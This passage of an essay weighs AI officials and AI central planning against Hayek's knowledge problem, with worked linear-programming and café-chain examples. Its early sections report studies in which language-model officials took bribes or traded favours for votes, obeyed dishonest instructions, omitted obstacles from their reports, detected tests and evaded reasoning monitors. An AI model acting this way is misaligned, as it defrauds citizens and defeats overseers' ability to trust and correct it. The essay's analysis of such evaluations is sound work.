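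In the experiment, Vedanta S P and Kumaraguru compared three structures of authority, which they labelled communist, socialist and federal. The labels are loose, and the simulations do not represent real countries. The communist version concentrates executive power in a few bodies. The socialist version has an elected parliament, a constitutional court and a formal role for labour organisations. The federal version separates the president from Congress and the courts.

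Another language model then read the transcripts in 28,112 segments and scored each for signs of corruption, on a severity scale from 0 to 5. A run of the simulation counted as severely corrupt if at least one segment scored 4 or higher for something like bribery, theft, fraud or favouritism. The table shows the percentage of runs that were severely corrupt. The number after each Qwen model's name is its size in billions of parameters, which are the numerical values set during training.

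| Model | Communist | Socialist | Federal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 50 | 10 | 17 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 10 | 0 | 40 |
| Qwen3.5, 0.8 | 60 | 30 | 50 |
| Qwen3.5, 2 | 70 | 80 | 70 |
| Qwen3.5, 4 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen3.5, 9 | 80 | 50 | 100 |

Vedanta S P and Kumaraguru's figures only weakly support their conclusion that, setting aside models that score close to 100% everywhere, the structure of government matters more than the choice of model. That conclusion would fit Klitgaard's formula, in which corruption depends on opportunity. But replacing GPT-5 mini with Claude under the communist structure reduces severe corruption by 40 percentage points, the same reduction as moving GPT-5 mini from the communist structure to the socialist one. The worst structure also differs between the two models.

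Each percentage also comes from only 8 to 12 runs. None of Claude's ten runs under the socialist structure was severely corrupt, but the true rate could be as high as 31%. The true rate behind its 40% under the federal structure could be anywhere from 12% to 74%. Among the Qwen models, corruption rises with size up to the model with 4 billion parameters, but the largest, with 9 billion, scored no higher than that model on any measure. The results therefore only partly support Vedanta S P and Kumaraguru's claim that corruption rises with size in these models. They also give no results to support their statement that simple safeguards helped in some settings, and their appendix lists the planned comparisons as not run.

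The scoring could make the models look worse than they were. When human raters checked 200 segments, they disagreed with about 18% of the judge's findings of corruption. The judge also missed about a quarter of the segments that the humans considered corrupt, so Vedanta S P and Kumaraguru describe their rates as slightly conservative. That makes sense for a count of segments, but each run had about 150 segments and a single one could make the whole run count as corrupt, so even rare false alarms could inflate the number of corrupt runs. One segment they cite as corrupt describes fuel smugglers bribing transport officers, which sounds more like an event in the story than something a model did in office.

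All six models were small or are now out of date, so the exact rates are a poor guide to how a system that a government might appoint today would behave. The experiment is still a problem for the simplest argument for a machine ruler, because none of these models had personal expenses, yet many of the transcripts apparently contained kickbacks or favours. Language models learn from human writing, which includes a great deal about corrupt ministers, and a model may imitate them even though it has no use for the money.

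*The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler game to study what happens when office comes with a salary. Five AI agents each received 20 tokens a round and decided how many to put into a common pool. The game multiplied the pool by 1.6 and divided it equally among them. An agent got back only 0.32 of each token it put in (1.6 ÷ 5), so each did best by contributing nothing, although the group did best if everyone contributed everything. Every five rounds, the agents elected one of themselves as manager, who could punish or reward the others.

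When the manager's post carried no salary, only Claude and Qwen offered other agents private deals to win or keep it. When it paid 5 tokens a round, all six models except GPT-4o did, and Qwen's rate rose from 12 to 26 deals per 100 turns. A private deal for votes is not always corrupt, since human politicians also make promises to voters. The tokens could not buy anything outside the game, and the models pursued them because the game used them to measure success. An AI official with any measure of success could have a similar weakness, because an outsider may be able to offer it more of whatever that measure counts.

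When Seyedin and colleagues hid the source of punishments from the agents, most of the models broke their promises more often, although DeepSeek stayed honest. Groups made up of copies of a single model never replaced their manager in 27 elections. The managers may simply have been doing well, but this result and the lenient manager in Anthropic's shop are both reasons for caution about using copies of an AI official to supervise it.

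### When the person in charge wants to cheat

A mayor who wants a road contract to go to a friend normally needs an engineer's help, and the engineer may refuse or tell a newspaper. Nils Köbis and colleagues studied what happens when the helper is a machine (*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, *Nature*, 2025). Participants reported die rolls and were paid more for higher numbers, so they could earn more by lying.

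About 95% of people were honest when they reported die rolls themselves. When they had to write exact rules for a machine that would report for them, about 75% were honest. Among participants who could only set the machine a general goal between accuracy and profit, more than 84% cheated. Setting a goal closer to profit lets people cheat without writing an explicit instruction to lie, such as "if the die shows 1, report 6", so they may feel less responsible.

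In further experiments, participants wrote instructions in ordinary language for either a human helper or a language model. They did not consistently ask the models to cheat more than they asked the humans, but the models usually obeyed fully dishonest instructions, while most of the human helpers refused. Telling the models that a specific kind of cheating was forbidden reduced it but usually did not stop it.

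These were small sums, and newer models may refuse more often. But the results suggest that replacing officials with obedient machines could remove one obstacle to corruption. The mayor would not need to mention the friend. An instruction to "support established local firms" might be enough if the friend's firm was the oldest in town, and the instruction would look respectable in the logs.

### Testing a machine before it takes office

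Supporters of AI officials can answer much of this by pointing out that an operator can record everything the software does, copy it, and test the copies before giving it any power. The town could run 1,000 old tenders through the system twice, changing only the names of the firms, and see whether the winners change. It could also offer copies of the system bribes, threaten them or feed them false records. A human engineer would soon become suspicious of so many offers. After a disputed award, a court could run the same bids through a stored copy many times, but it can only ask an engineer to remember what happened. Vedanta S P and Kumaraguru themselves recommend such stress tests before an AI system receives real authority, along with logs that auditors can check and human oversight of important actions.

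Such tests would probably have caught the discounts in Anthropic's shop, but they are less likely to catch a deliberately planted flaw. If the system favours any bid that contains a certain phrase, it will pass all 1,000 trials unless one of the old bids contains that phrase. The results also apply only to the version tested. If the operator later rewrites the instructions, the town is using a system that nobody has tested. The town therefore needs a way to confirm which version is running and a record of every change, kept by somebody other than the operator. Albania has promised that auditors will be able to check Diella's decisions, but IntelliNews noted that as of August 2026 the government had not fully explained how Diella would oversee tenders. If AKSHI kept the logs, auditors would depend on the agency that prosecutors were investigating.

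Recent models have done better on some tests of conduct and worse on others. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that its two new models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than the earlier GPT-6 Astra. They scored about the same on most of its other tests of whether models behave as intended. But on two tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions.

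An AI official could help a corrupt firm without being corrupt itself if it fails to report a problem it runs into. Suppose it is ranking bids for a road contract, and the inspection report on one firm's last road is missing from the file. An honest engineer would ask for the report before ranking the bids. If the AI ranks them anyway without mentioning the gap, the firm has a reason to pay a clerk to lose the report.

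According to OpenAI's technical report on the new models, quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of detecting when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence if the system can detect the test, just as even a corrupt engineer would refuse a bribe from someone he recognised as an undercover police officer. The town could partly get round this by also paying an outside engineer to judge one real tender in every twenty again, picked at random after the contracts are signed, so that neither the system nor anyone who had tampered with it could predict which ones would be checked.

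## The local knowledge that calculation cannot supply

Suppose the town's AI system passes every test of its honesty, nobody has tampered with it, and an independent auditor holds its logs. It still has to find out that water stands at the bottom of the hill every March. In the socialist calculation debate, economists have argued for a century about whether a central authority could know enough to decide well. They mostly assumed honest planners, so their arguments apply to an incorruptible machine with little change.

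### Mises and the price of a road roller

The debate began in Vienna after the First World War. The economist Otto Neurath argued that the war had shown that a government could plan a complex economy, and that money might even become unnecessary, according to Knowledge Problem's *AI and Economic Calculation*, a post by the economist Lynne Kiesling. Ludwig von Mises disagreed. Mises (1920), in *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth*, argued roughly as follows:

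1. A socialist state owns all the means of production, such as land, factories and machines.
2. Nobody can buy or sell these things, because they have only one owner.
3. Things that nobody exchanges have no market prices.
4. Without those prices, planners cannot add up what each way of making something costs, so they cannot tell which way wastes the least.

*Economic Calculation in the Socialist Society* (Hoff, 1949) explains Mises's point that planners need prices for capital goods and half-finished materials, even if shops still might put prices on bread and shoes. Suppose the town could build its road in asphalt or concrete. Asphalt takes more bitumen, while concrete takes more cement and lasts longer. An engineer in a market economy can compare the two in euros, because prices reflect what other people would pay to use the same bitumen or road roller elsewhere. A planner without prices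 has only tonnes of material and hours of work, with no common unit for comparing the two roads.

Megger (2025), in *Central Planning, Computing Technology, and Economic Problems*, agrees with Mises that central planning must fail, but thinks it is a mistake to base the argument on the lack of a common unit. A planner who knew every production technique could work out, without using prices, which combinations of goods the available resources would yield.

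### Lange's planning board

In 1908 the Italian economist Enrico Barone had already described a planned economy as a set of equations, with prices among the unknowns. In principle, then, planners could calculate the missing prices. Hayek (1935) published Barone's essay in English in the same volume as Mises's. According to Outlook India's *The Chase for India's First Computers*, Hayek replied that nobody could solve thousands of equations in any reasonable time.

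The Polish economist Oskar Lange proposed in 1936 that planners could find prices by trial and error instead of solving equations. A planning board would announce a price for each good, and the managers of state firms would treat it as fixed when deciding what to buy and make. The board would raise the price of anything in short supply and lower the price of anything left over. Suppose it prices bitumen at 400 euros a tonne. Road builders ask for 1,200 tonnes a month, but refineries supply only 1,000. The board tries 450 euros. Some builders switch to concrete, the refineries produce a little more, and supply and demand meet at 1,080 tonnes. The board has found a workable price for a capital good that no private person owns by watching only for queues and unsold stock.

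Lange's scheme answers much of Mises's argument, since it shows that prices do not require private owners. It works less well for custom goods that firms order only once, because the board has no chance to correct the price by trial and error. *The Epistemic Impossibility of Economic Calculation* (Karadimas, 2023) also recounts Hayek's objection that competition is how people discover the lowest cost of making something. If the board dictates the price, no rival can undercut it, and the planners may never learn that somebody could have done the job for less.

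### What a user of tin learns from its price

Hayek (1945) described the *knowledge problem* in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*. No single mind ever has all the facts about resources, techniques and people's wants, because they exist only as scattered and often contradictory pieces in the heads of separate people. If one mind did have them all, he wrote, finding the best plan would be a problem of pure logic.

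Hayek was thinking mainly of "the knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place". His followers call it local knowledge, though he never used that term, according to Econlib's *Russ and Pete's Excellent Adventure into the Socialist Calculation Debate*. One of his examples is a shipper who makes a living by finding cargo for ships that would otherwise sail half empty. He thought such knowledge could not reach a central authority as statistics, because statisticians have to lump together things that differ in place and quality. For example, a table might list 40 road rollers in the province, while the crews know that one has a cracked drum and another is free until Thursday.

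Hayek concluded that the "man on the spot" should decide. But that person knows little about the rest of the economy, so he might use up materials that other people need more. Hayek's answer was the price system, which he illustrated with tin.

Suppose someone finds a profitable new use for tin, or a major source of it disappears. In either case, tin becomes scarcer and its price rises. A firm that uses tin learns from the price that some of what it used to buy is now worth more elsewhere, and that it should use less. It doesn't need to know which event happened, where the new demand is, or what other users plan to do. As firms turn to substitutes, those become scarcer and their prices rise too. The adjustment spreads to the substitutes for the substitutes and to everything people make from any of them, though hardly anyone involved knows how it started.

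The price also determines which users stop buying. Suppose tin rises from 30 to 36 euros a kilo. A cannery switches to glass jars, which are cheaper for it once tin costs more than 33 euros. An electronics firm that would pay up to 80 euros a kilo for the tin in its solder keeps buying. To get the same result, a planner would need to know both firms' limits and the limit of every other user of tin, including some who have never worked out their own.

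Hayek admitted that these adjustments are probably never perfect. The statistician Cosma Shalizi is much harsher in *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You* (2012). He calls the conditions under which prices contain all the information a decision-maker needs "so extreme as to be absurd", and points out that a market registers people's needs only as far as they can pay. Large parts of every capitalist economy also run on orders inside firms rather than on prices.

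A tender for a road contract has some of the advantages of a price. A firm with an idle roller can bid low, and the town benefits without having to know about the roller. An AI system that compares bids therefore needs less local knowledge than one that plans the work itself. But the system can't tell from a low bid that the firm has just lost its best foreman. The town also has to choose which road to mend before it invites bids, and residents do not bid for that. Hayek's point about local knowledge still applies to this choice, since residents know things about their streets that officials don't, but the town can't leave the choice to the market, as he recommended. Karadimas similarly says that Hayek's argument, unlike Mises's, also applies to modern democracies, where governments regulate without knowing enough about the people affected.

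### Four kinds of missing knowledge

Kiesling describes this knowledge as, among other things, dispersed, private, often tacit and sometimes ephemeral. These qualities often occur together, but they cause different problems for a central decision-maker. A better computer would help with some of these problems much more than others.

*Scattered knowledge* is easy to state but spread over many people. In a block of 60 flats, each household knows which week in August it will be away, but nobody knows which week would be best for turning off the water. If all 60 households enter their dates, a computer will find the emptiest week at once, and it could do the same for 60,000.

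Other knowledge goes out of date quickly. A baker knows at four o'clock that eleven loaves are left, but by five the number has changed. Faster calculation is useful only if the data also arrives quickly. A planner who gets the bakery's figures every Friday will be using four-day-old figures on Tuesday, however fast the computer is. A till that reported each sale as it happened would help the planner more than a faster processor.

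*Tacit knowledge* is know-how that people use but cannot fully put into words. A baker can feel when dough has been kneaded enough, but the recipe reads only "until smooth". No calculation can use this skill until someone has turned it into data, a step economists call *codification*. A model trained on enough examples might pick up part of the skill without a written rule, but that would depend on the examples, not on how fast the model calculates.

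Hayek's knowledge of time and place differs from tacit knowledge, which is hard to put into words, although Gmeiner and Harper, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Calculation*, treat the second as a later name for the first. The fact that a foreman has left the firm, for example, is local but easy to state. Bakers have tacit knowledge of how good dough feels, but it is much the same in every bakery.

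Finally, some knowledge does not exist until people try something out. If somebody wants to open a café on a quiet corner, the neighbours cannot reliably say whether they would go, since they have never had the choice. Gmeiner and Harper report that around 40% of new consumer products fail, and that only about half of the American firms founded in 2012 lasted five years. Many of the founders had presumably studied their market and put in their own savings. A computer could compare the corner with a thousand existing cafés and rule out some hopeless sites, but somebody would still have to open the café to find out whether enough people would come.

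None of this proves that a central decision-maker could never have the knowledge. Hayek thought it "just conceptually possible" that a single mind with all the information could reach the same result as the market, so Karadimas reads him as describing a practical obstacle. Karadimas argues for a stronger conclusion, on the grounds that AI systems hold only representations of local events, which leave things out, while people on the spot observe the events directly. But a town engineer also works largely from reports, which can leave a lot out and still support the right decision.

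Megger tries to show that economic problems are not computational at all, drawing on the philosopher John Searle's argument that a computer manipulates symbols without understanding them. This seems irrelevant to a town, since a system that ordered the right amount of bitumen would be useful whether or not it understood what bitumen was. Hayek's practical version of the argument is more modest but harder to dismiss.

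### A plan as a linear programme

By 1967 Lange thought computers had answered Hayek's objection. If he were rewriting his essay, he said, his reply would be "so what's the trouble?" He believed a computer could solve the equations in less than a second, and he now considered the market's process of trial and error old-fashioned.

The natural tool for the job is *linear programming*, a method for getting the most out of limited resources. According to C4SS's *Mathematical Optimization and the Economic Calculation Problem*, the Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich devised it in 1939 after he was asked to plan production for the plywood industry. *Programming the USSR* describes how he hoped to use it on the whole national economy as well as on single plants.

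A small example shows how it works. A town depot has 100 tonnes of asphalt for the season. Repairing a street takes 10 tonnes and repairing a footpath takes 4. There are 8 broken streets and 15 broken footpaths. The council decides that a repaired street is worth 30 points and a repaired footpath 14. With *s* for the number of streets and *f* for the number of footpaths, the problem is:

Maximise 30*s* + 14*f*

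subject to 10*s* + 4*f* ≤ 100, 0 ≤ *s* ≤ 8 and 0 ≤ *f* ≤ 15

Repairing a street earns 3 points per tonne of asphalt (30 ÷ 10) and repairing a footpath earns 3.5 (14 ÷ 4), so footpaths come first. Repairing all 15 footpaths uses 60 tonnes, and the remaining 40 tonnes are enough for 4 streets. The total is 330 points (15 × 14 + 4 × 30).

No such shortcut exists with thousands of goods and inputs. The American mathematician George Dantzig's *simplex method* of 1947 starts from one extreme plan and keeps moving to a better neighbouring one until none is better. Here it could start with no repairs, then move to 8 streets and no footpaths (240 points), 8 streets and 5 footpaths (310), and finally 4 streets and 15 footpaths (330). It stops there because the only other neighbouring plan, no streets and 15 footpaths, scores 210. The simplex method remains one of the most widely used tools for logistics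 and supply chains, according to Quanta Magazine's *Researchers Discover the Optimal Way to Optimize* (2025).

The solution also gives asphalt a *shadow price* of 3 points a tonne, because one more tonne would repair another tenth of a street, worth 3 points. A foreman who knew only this price could judge other jobs. For example, patching a car park with 5 tonnes would be worthwhile only if the result were worth at least 15 points. Mises said that planners would lack this kind of price, but the calculation has produced one without a market in asphalt.

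### How the work grows with the number of goods

Shalizi asked how long it would take to do the same for the Soviet Union. For the best methods he knew of in 2012, the guaranteed limit on the number of arithmetic steps was roughly proportional to

(*m* + *n*)^1.5 × *n*² × log(1/*ε*)

where *n* is the number of quantities to choose, *m* is the number of constraints and *ε* is the error that the planner will accept. If the constraints increase in step with the quantities, the work grows like *n*^3.5. A problem 1,000 times larger then takes about 30 billion times as much work (1,000^3.5).

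The economist Alec Nove counted 12 million distinct products in the Soviet economy of 1983. Commercial software could solve a problem of that size in a few minutes on a desktop computer, and Shalizi generously assumed it would take one second. But a winter coat in Smolensk is no use to somebody in Moscow, so a plan has to treat the same product in different places as different goods. With only 1,000 locations, the plan has to set 12 billion quantities, and the calculation would take 30 billion seconds, or about 1,000 years.

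Accepting a less exact plan hardly shortens the computation, because the error enters the formula for computing time only through a logarithm. Lange's idea of having planners set only prices doesn't help either, since computing the best prices is as hard as computing the best plan, as far as anyone knew in 2012. Planners could divide the economy into parts and plan each one separately, which would be far quicker. But all the parts compete for the same workers, so the separate plans would clash unless something coordinated them. Shalizi observes that the parts would then look very much like firms, and their clashes like a market.

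His figure of 1,000 years is a worst-case limit using 2012 methods, so a real economy might be easier to solve. It could also be harder, because linear programming assumes that the 10,000th unit takes the same resources as the first. A town that hires a paving machine for a week pays the same whether it paves one street or five. No general method quickly solves large problems with such fixed costs.

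In November 2026, AI solved a famous open problem about linear programming. Researchers had known since the 1970s that the number of arithmetic steps need not explode as problems grow. But in the methods they had, the number of steps also depended on how many digits the data contained, as Huiberts explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*. Entering a figure as 4.0173 tonnes instead of 4 could add steps and make each one slower. In a *strongly polynomial* algorithm, the number of steps depends only on the number of quantities and constraints, and grows no faster than some fixed power of them. *A strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programs* (2024) settled a special case in June 2024, but it was still unknown whether such an algorithm existed for all linear programmes. OpenAI released a general one on 24 November 2026, as Kalai (2026) reports in *The Polynomial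 Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*.

On the same day, OpenAI released a proof that, for some problems, every route between certain extreme plans is extremely long. This rules out a fast simplex method in its textbook form. Huiberts expects little practical effect, because the software people use differs from the textbook version and the smallest problem in the proof is enormous.

The new algorithm may not shorten Shalizi's 1,000 years. The running time of a strongly polynomial algorithm can grow as a high power of the problem's size, so such an algorithm can still be slower than existing software on 12 billion quantities. But critics of a machine planner would be unwise to rely on computing time. Shalizi calculated that half a century of steady improvement in computers would provide the necessary 30-billion-fold speedup, and AI is now finding algorithms that people had sought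 for decades.

### Where the numbers come from

Even if a computer could solve any linear programme instantly, the depot's computer would still need the 4 tonnes per footpath and the 14 points. The table shows the best plan if one of these figures changes and the other numbers stay the same.

| Asphalt per footpath (tonnes) | Points per footpath | Streets repaired | Footpaths repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
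| 4 | 14 | 4 | 15 |
| 5 | 14 | 8 | 4 |
| 4 | 11 | 8 | 5 |

An error of one tonne reverses the town's priorities. The foreman may know that the footpaths by the river lie on soft ground and need a thicker layer, but a computer given the wrong figure will solve the wrong problem, however good its algorithm is. *Optimizing things in the USSR* (Said, 2016) recounts the complaint of a researcher in a 1973 book on Soviet planning, who spent 90% of the time cleaning data and only 10% modelling. Faster solving would have sped up part of that 10%. Shalizi adds that people will lie to planners about what they have and can make, and that mathematics offers no good way round this.

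The 14 points are different because nobody can measure them. They express how much the council cares about people on foot compared with people in cars, so they belong to the system's objective. Proposals for computerised planning tend to take such choices as given. *Application of Artificial Intelligence Techniques to Economic Planning*, for example, starts from a list of outputs the planners want and does not consider how they arrived at it. Kantorovich sometimes avoided setting values by fixing the proportions of the goods instead, such as three nappies for every towel, but somebody still has to choose the proportions.

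A private firm can compare products by profit. A government has no equivalent figure, and Shalizi doubts that anyone could supply one for millions of goods. Voters could choose between short summaries of rival plans, but officials or their software would have to fill in the details, and each detail would favour some people over others. People also misjudge what they want, so planners would need to learn from the plan's results. In a market, firms learn some of this from what sells.

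These difficulties are manageable for a single depot. The foreman can correct the 4 with a phone call, and the council can debate the 14 for an evening. A national plan would need billions of such numbers, and many would change before anyone had finished checking them.

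## How much local knowledge AI can collect and use

In the depot example, only the foreman knew that the footpaths by the river needed thicker asphalt. An AI system might work this out by reading forty years of repair notes and finding that those footpaths crack sooner than the rest. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI’s Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that AI can capture so much knowledge of this kind that Hayek's reason for leaving decisions to people on the spot is weakening. Lange had promised only faster calculation, so their argument is a more serious challenge to Hayek.

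### What AI can turn into data

AI can read old paper records that nobody had time to type up. It can learn a skill from examples, such as transcripts of experts' conversations, even if the experts can't explain what they do. It can also find patterns that people had not noticed, for instance in fraudulent payments. Once this knowledge is in a model, copying it to headquarters costs almost nothing. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig suggest that Walmart's head office, which analyses data from its stores' tills, may now know more than a local shopkeeper about half-empty lorries, surplus stock and a customer's loyalty to peppermint ice cream.

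These examples weaken one common defence of Hayek. Boettke, Candela and Truitt (2024), in *The Socialist Calculation Debate*, argue that no computer can use tacit knowledge, because by definition it can't be put into words. But a baker who can't describe good dough still handles it differently from bad dough, and a model can learn the difference from a recording. The recording may leave out something important, such as how the dough feels, but better sensors and more data could fix that.

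Other knowledge is easy to put into words, but the people who have it prefer not to share it. A road firm that has lost its best foreman will not mention this in its bid. In July 2026 the AI company Thinking Machines made a similar point, describing productive knowledge as "tacit, local, fleeting, and held privately by those who acquired it" (quoted by DBx, 2026, on the blog Cafe Hayek). *AI, Central Planning, and Hayek's Knowledge Problem* (Zou, 2025) also lists truthful reporting and the gaming of targets among the problems of planning with AI. If a province allocates asphalt by the number of potholes each town reports, the towns will report more potholes. Cameras on bin lorries could check the pothole counts, but they would not reveal that the road firm had lost its foreman.

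### A chain with two cafés

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig built a mathematical model of how AI's ability to collect and use local knowledge affects who should be in charge. Suppose a chain has a headquarters and two cafés, each with its own manager. Whoever owns a café's premises and ovens decides whatever the contracts leave open. Headquarters owns both cafés under central ownership, while each manager owns the café they run under local ownership.

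Each manager can spend time learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat. No contract can specify this effort, so a manager will put in more only if she expects to keep more of the money it brings in. Headquarters can also put in effort. The three parties then divide the earnings, and a manager who could do well without the others gets a larger share.

The model divides the earnings by the *Shapley value*, which pays each party the average of what it adds across all six orders in which the three could join the business. The two managers cannot team up without headquarters, so in the three orders where a manager arrives before headquarters, she can only work alone. In one order she joins only headquarters, and in the other two she arrives last and joins both headquarters and the other manager. What her effort adds in these three situations therefore gets weights of 1/2, 1/6 and 1/3.

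Suppose she spends one more hour learning about the neighbourhood. Let *T* be what the hour adds when all three parties work together, and *v* what it adds when she works only with headquarters and they have only her café. The model needs two more quantities:

- *λ* (lambda), which is at least 1, is the gain from coordination. If headquarters can run both cafés together, the hour adds *λv* instead of *v*.
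- *α* (alpha), between 0 and 1, is what the manager can achieve alone. With her own café but no headquarters, the hour adds *αv*.

Under local ownership, the extra hour earns her

*T*/3 + *v*/6 + *αv*/2

If headquarters owns the cafés, she has no café to fall back on, so she loses the last term. The middle term depends on whether her knowledge can move.

Suppose first that AI cannot collect and use a manager's local knowledge. A café is then useless without that knowledge, so owning the other café does not help headquarters when it is working with one manager. An hour spent learning about the neighbourhood earns the manager only *T*/3 + *v*/6, so she learns less about it. Headquarters has no more reason to make an effort than before. Local ownership is therefore better, however large *λ* is. Hayek reached the same conclusion, but he was considering what people already know, not their incentive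 to learn it.

Now suppose AI can copy each manager's knowledge to headquarters. Headquarters can then coordinate both cafés even when it is working with only one manager, and the hour earns her *T*/3 + *λv*/6. This is more than she would earn under local ownership if *λ*/6 is greater than 1/6 + *α*/2, which simplifies to

*λ* > 1 + 3*α*

Headquarters also has more reason to put in effort, so central ownership is better. If *α* is 0.2, coordination must make the hour more than 1.6 times as valuable. If a café can do nothing without the chain's recipes and suppliers, *α* is 0 and any gain from coordination is enough.

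This condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a chain that fails it may still do better under central ownership. For example, with *α* at 0.2 and *λ* at 1.5, the managers would learn more under local ownership, but central ownership could still be better overall if headquarters' effort were worth much more than theirs.

In slides about the paper, Hitzig and Brynjolfsson (2025) summarized its underlying principle as "co-locate knowledge and decision-making". Hayek wanted the people who have the knowledge to make the decisions, but AI might make it easier to move that knowledge to the decision-makers.

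### When headquarters can follow only some branches

Sending knowledge to headquarters is no use if nobody there has time to study it. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig therefore extend the model to *N* branches, of which headquarters can process only *K*. Coordination helps only in those *K* branches. If the branches are all alike, central ownership is better when

*λ* > (*N*/*K*) × (1 + *α*(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1))

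When there are two branches and headquarters can process both, this condition is the same as the earlier one. Like that one, it is sufficient but not necessary. The table gives the value that *λ* must exceed in a chain of 100 branches.

| Branches headquarters can process (*K*) | Threshold if *α* = 0.2 | Threshold if *α* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6.0 | 8.1 |
| 50 | 2.4 | 3.2 |
| 100 | 1.2 | 1.6 |

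When *α* is 0.2, a headquarters that can follow only 20 branches needs coordination to make effort six times as valuable, which seems unlikely for cafés. One that can follow all 100 needs coordination to make effort only about 20% more valuable. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect AI to raise *K* a great deal. They cite an estimate that people reason consciously at only about 60 bits per second. AI models in 2025 could take in up to a couple of thousand pages at once and look up more when needed.

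Brynjolfsson and Hitzig assume that *λ* is the same for every branch, however many others headquarters coordinates it with, and admit that this is a strong assumption. In practice the gain also varies between tasks. Suppose a province has 100 road depots. Before a hard frost, a central system that moves salt and gritting lorries between them could do far more than 100 foremen acting separately. Filling potholes in one town hardly affects the next, so coordinating that work would gain little. The province could sensibly centralise gritting and leave potholes to the foremen.

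### Evidence from shops

Most of the evidence for the model comes from American retailing. In the 1980s the headquarters of Mrs. Fields Cookies built a computer system and used it to tell each store when to mix dough, which cookies to bake, when to call in extra staff and when to hand out free samples. Co-founder Debbi Fields said the store manager's job was "to execute the plan – not to plan". Walmart began linking its stores to headquarters by satellite in 1987, and central managers came to decide which items each store would stock, and how many.

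Large chains have also taken market share from small shops. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig report that the four largest firms' share of American retailing rose from under 15% in the 1970s to over 40%. Retailers with fewer than 100 employees took more than half of retail spending in 1982 but about a quarter by 2017. Other studies they cite link growth in firms' size and market share to heavy spending on information technology.

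This fits the model, but it is weak evidence about AI. Most of these changes happened before modern AI existed, and chains can grow for other reasons, such as buying their rivals. A large chain may also leave many decisions to its store managers, so market share is a poor measure of who makes them. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig leave it to future research to test whether firms centralise decisions after adopting AI. The Mrs. Fields system does show that even 1980s computers could run shops that all sell the same few products.

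Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also accept that some decisions will stay local. AI does worse on rare cases, because it has few examples to learn from, and it is bad at predicting what people with unusual tastes want. Delay matters too, since a drone in combat may have to react before a distant controller could answer. Laws may require a human decision, and people may prefer one. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect cases where AI falls short to become a smaller part of the economy as it improves. But a government cannot ignore rare cases as easily as a cookie chain can, because a family with unusual circumstances can't choose another welfare office the way a customer can choose another shop.

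AI might also give local branches more power. Avi Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, points out that much of a franchise's tacit knowledge, such as how to run marketing and supply chains, is at headquarters, while the branches follow a manual. If AI makes that knowledge available to anyone, a restaurant owner could forecast demand as well as a chain does and might no longer need the chain. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig allow for this in their model, though they think central control will still prevail where coordination matters most. In government, a small town could gain purchasing skills that only a ministry can afford today.

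### From a chain of shops to a state

Some socialists cite companies like Walmart as a sign that planning can work on a huge scale. Goldfarb doubts whether a model of firms can support conclusions about Hayek and socialism.

A firm plans using prices set outside it. Walmart decides by command which lorry goes to which store, but it pays market prices for lorries, land and labour, and can compare the cost of running its own lorries with a haulier's quote. Boettke, Candela and Truitt draw on the economist Ronald Coase, who argued in 1937 that a firm grows until organising one more task itself costs as much as paying someone else to do it. The firm needs outside prices to make that comparison. On this view, socialist planners were wrong to assume, without checking, that an economy is best run as a single firm.

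Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model does not address this problem, because it assumes the value of what the cafés produce is already known. A real chain can measure that value in money. If one headquarters owned every café, bakery and flour mill in the country, it would have no market prices for ovens or flour. It could calculate substitutes, like the depot's shadow price for asphalt, but only from figures somebody had supplied.

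Firms can also fail. If the Mrs. Fields system had led every store to bake cookies that nobody liked, customers would have gone to other bakeries, and in time the company would have changed the system or closed. A state that owned all the bakeries would still notice the unsold cookies, but its customers would have nowhere else to go.

The model also assumes that headquarters and the managers agree on who should own the cafés. Citizens can rarely negotiate with a government in this way, and the government may want something they do not. In a 2023 article for Project Syndicate, Daron Acemoglu argues that Stalin had enough information to prevent the famine that killed five million Ukrainians in the early 1930s, but used it to take as much grain as possible. Better data would only have helped Stalin take more grain.

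The objections about prices and rivals matter less for a town. It buys bitumen at market prices, it can compare its costs with those of the next town, and unhappy residents can move there. In these respects, a public works agency run by an AI system would be more like a café chain than a planned economy. But bad planning would not bankrupt the agency, so the town would need another way to detect it.

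### Knowledge that nobody has yet

AI could do much to gather scattered knowledge, keep it up to date and record skills. Economists who defend Hayek today mostly rely on the fourth kind of missing knowledge, which does not exist until somebody tries something.

People like Jack Ma, the founder of the Chinese company Alibaba, have predicted that big data would make a planned economy possible. In *On the feasibility of technosocialism* (2023), as summarised by the blog Conversable Economist, Boettke and Candela reply that Ma, like Lange before him, mistakes a problem of knowledge for one of computation. They describe a market as "a social learning process". In *Big Data, Quantum Computing, and the Economic Calculation Debate* (2023), Phelan and Wenzel conclude that planners could not replace the market even with no limits on the amount, speed or variety of data, because the market does more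 than gather scattered information. Zou similarly distinguishes prediction from discovery, but accepts that AI can improve planning inside firms and governments as long as a competitive market surrounds them.

How much this matters depends on how much there is to discover. Spyridon Samothrakis, a computer scientist whom Boettke, Candela and Truitt quote, argued in 2021 that most people want much the same things first, such as food, shelter, electricity and health care. Where habits change slowly, ordinary machine learning can forecast demand. Boettke, Candela and Truitt reply that people want very different forms of shelter, and that "basic communication" once meant a landline and now means a smartphone. A system could forecast next winter's demand for road salt quite well from past winters, but it could not have predicted the invention of the smartphone from data on landlines. Demand for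 most of a town's public works is more like demand for road salt, because it can be forecast from past use.

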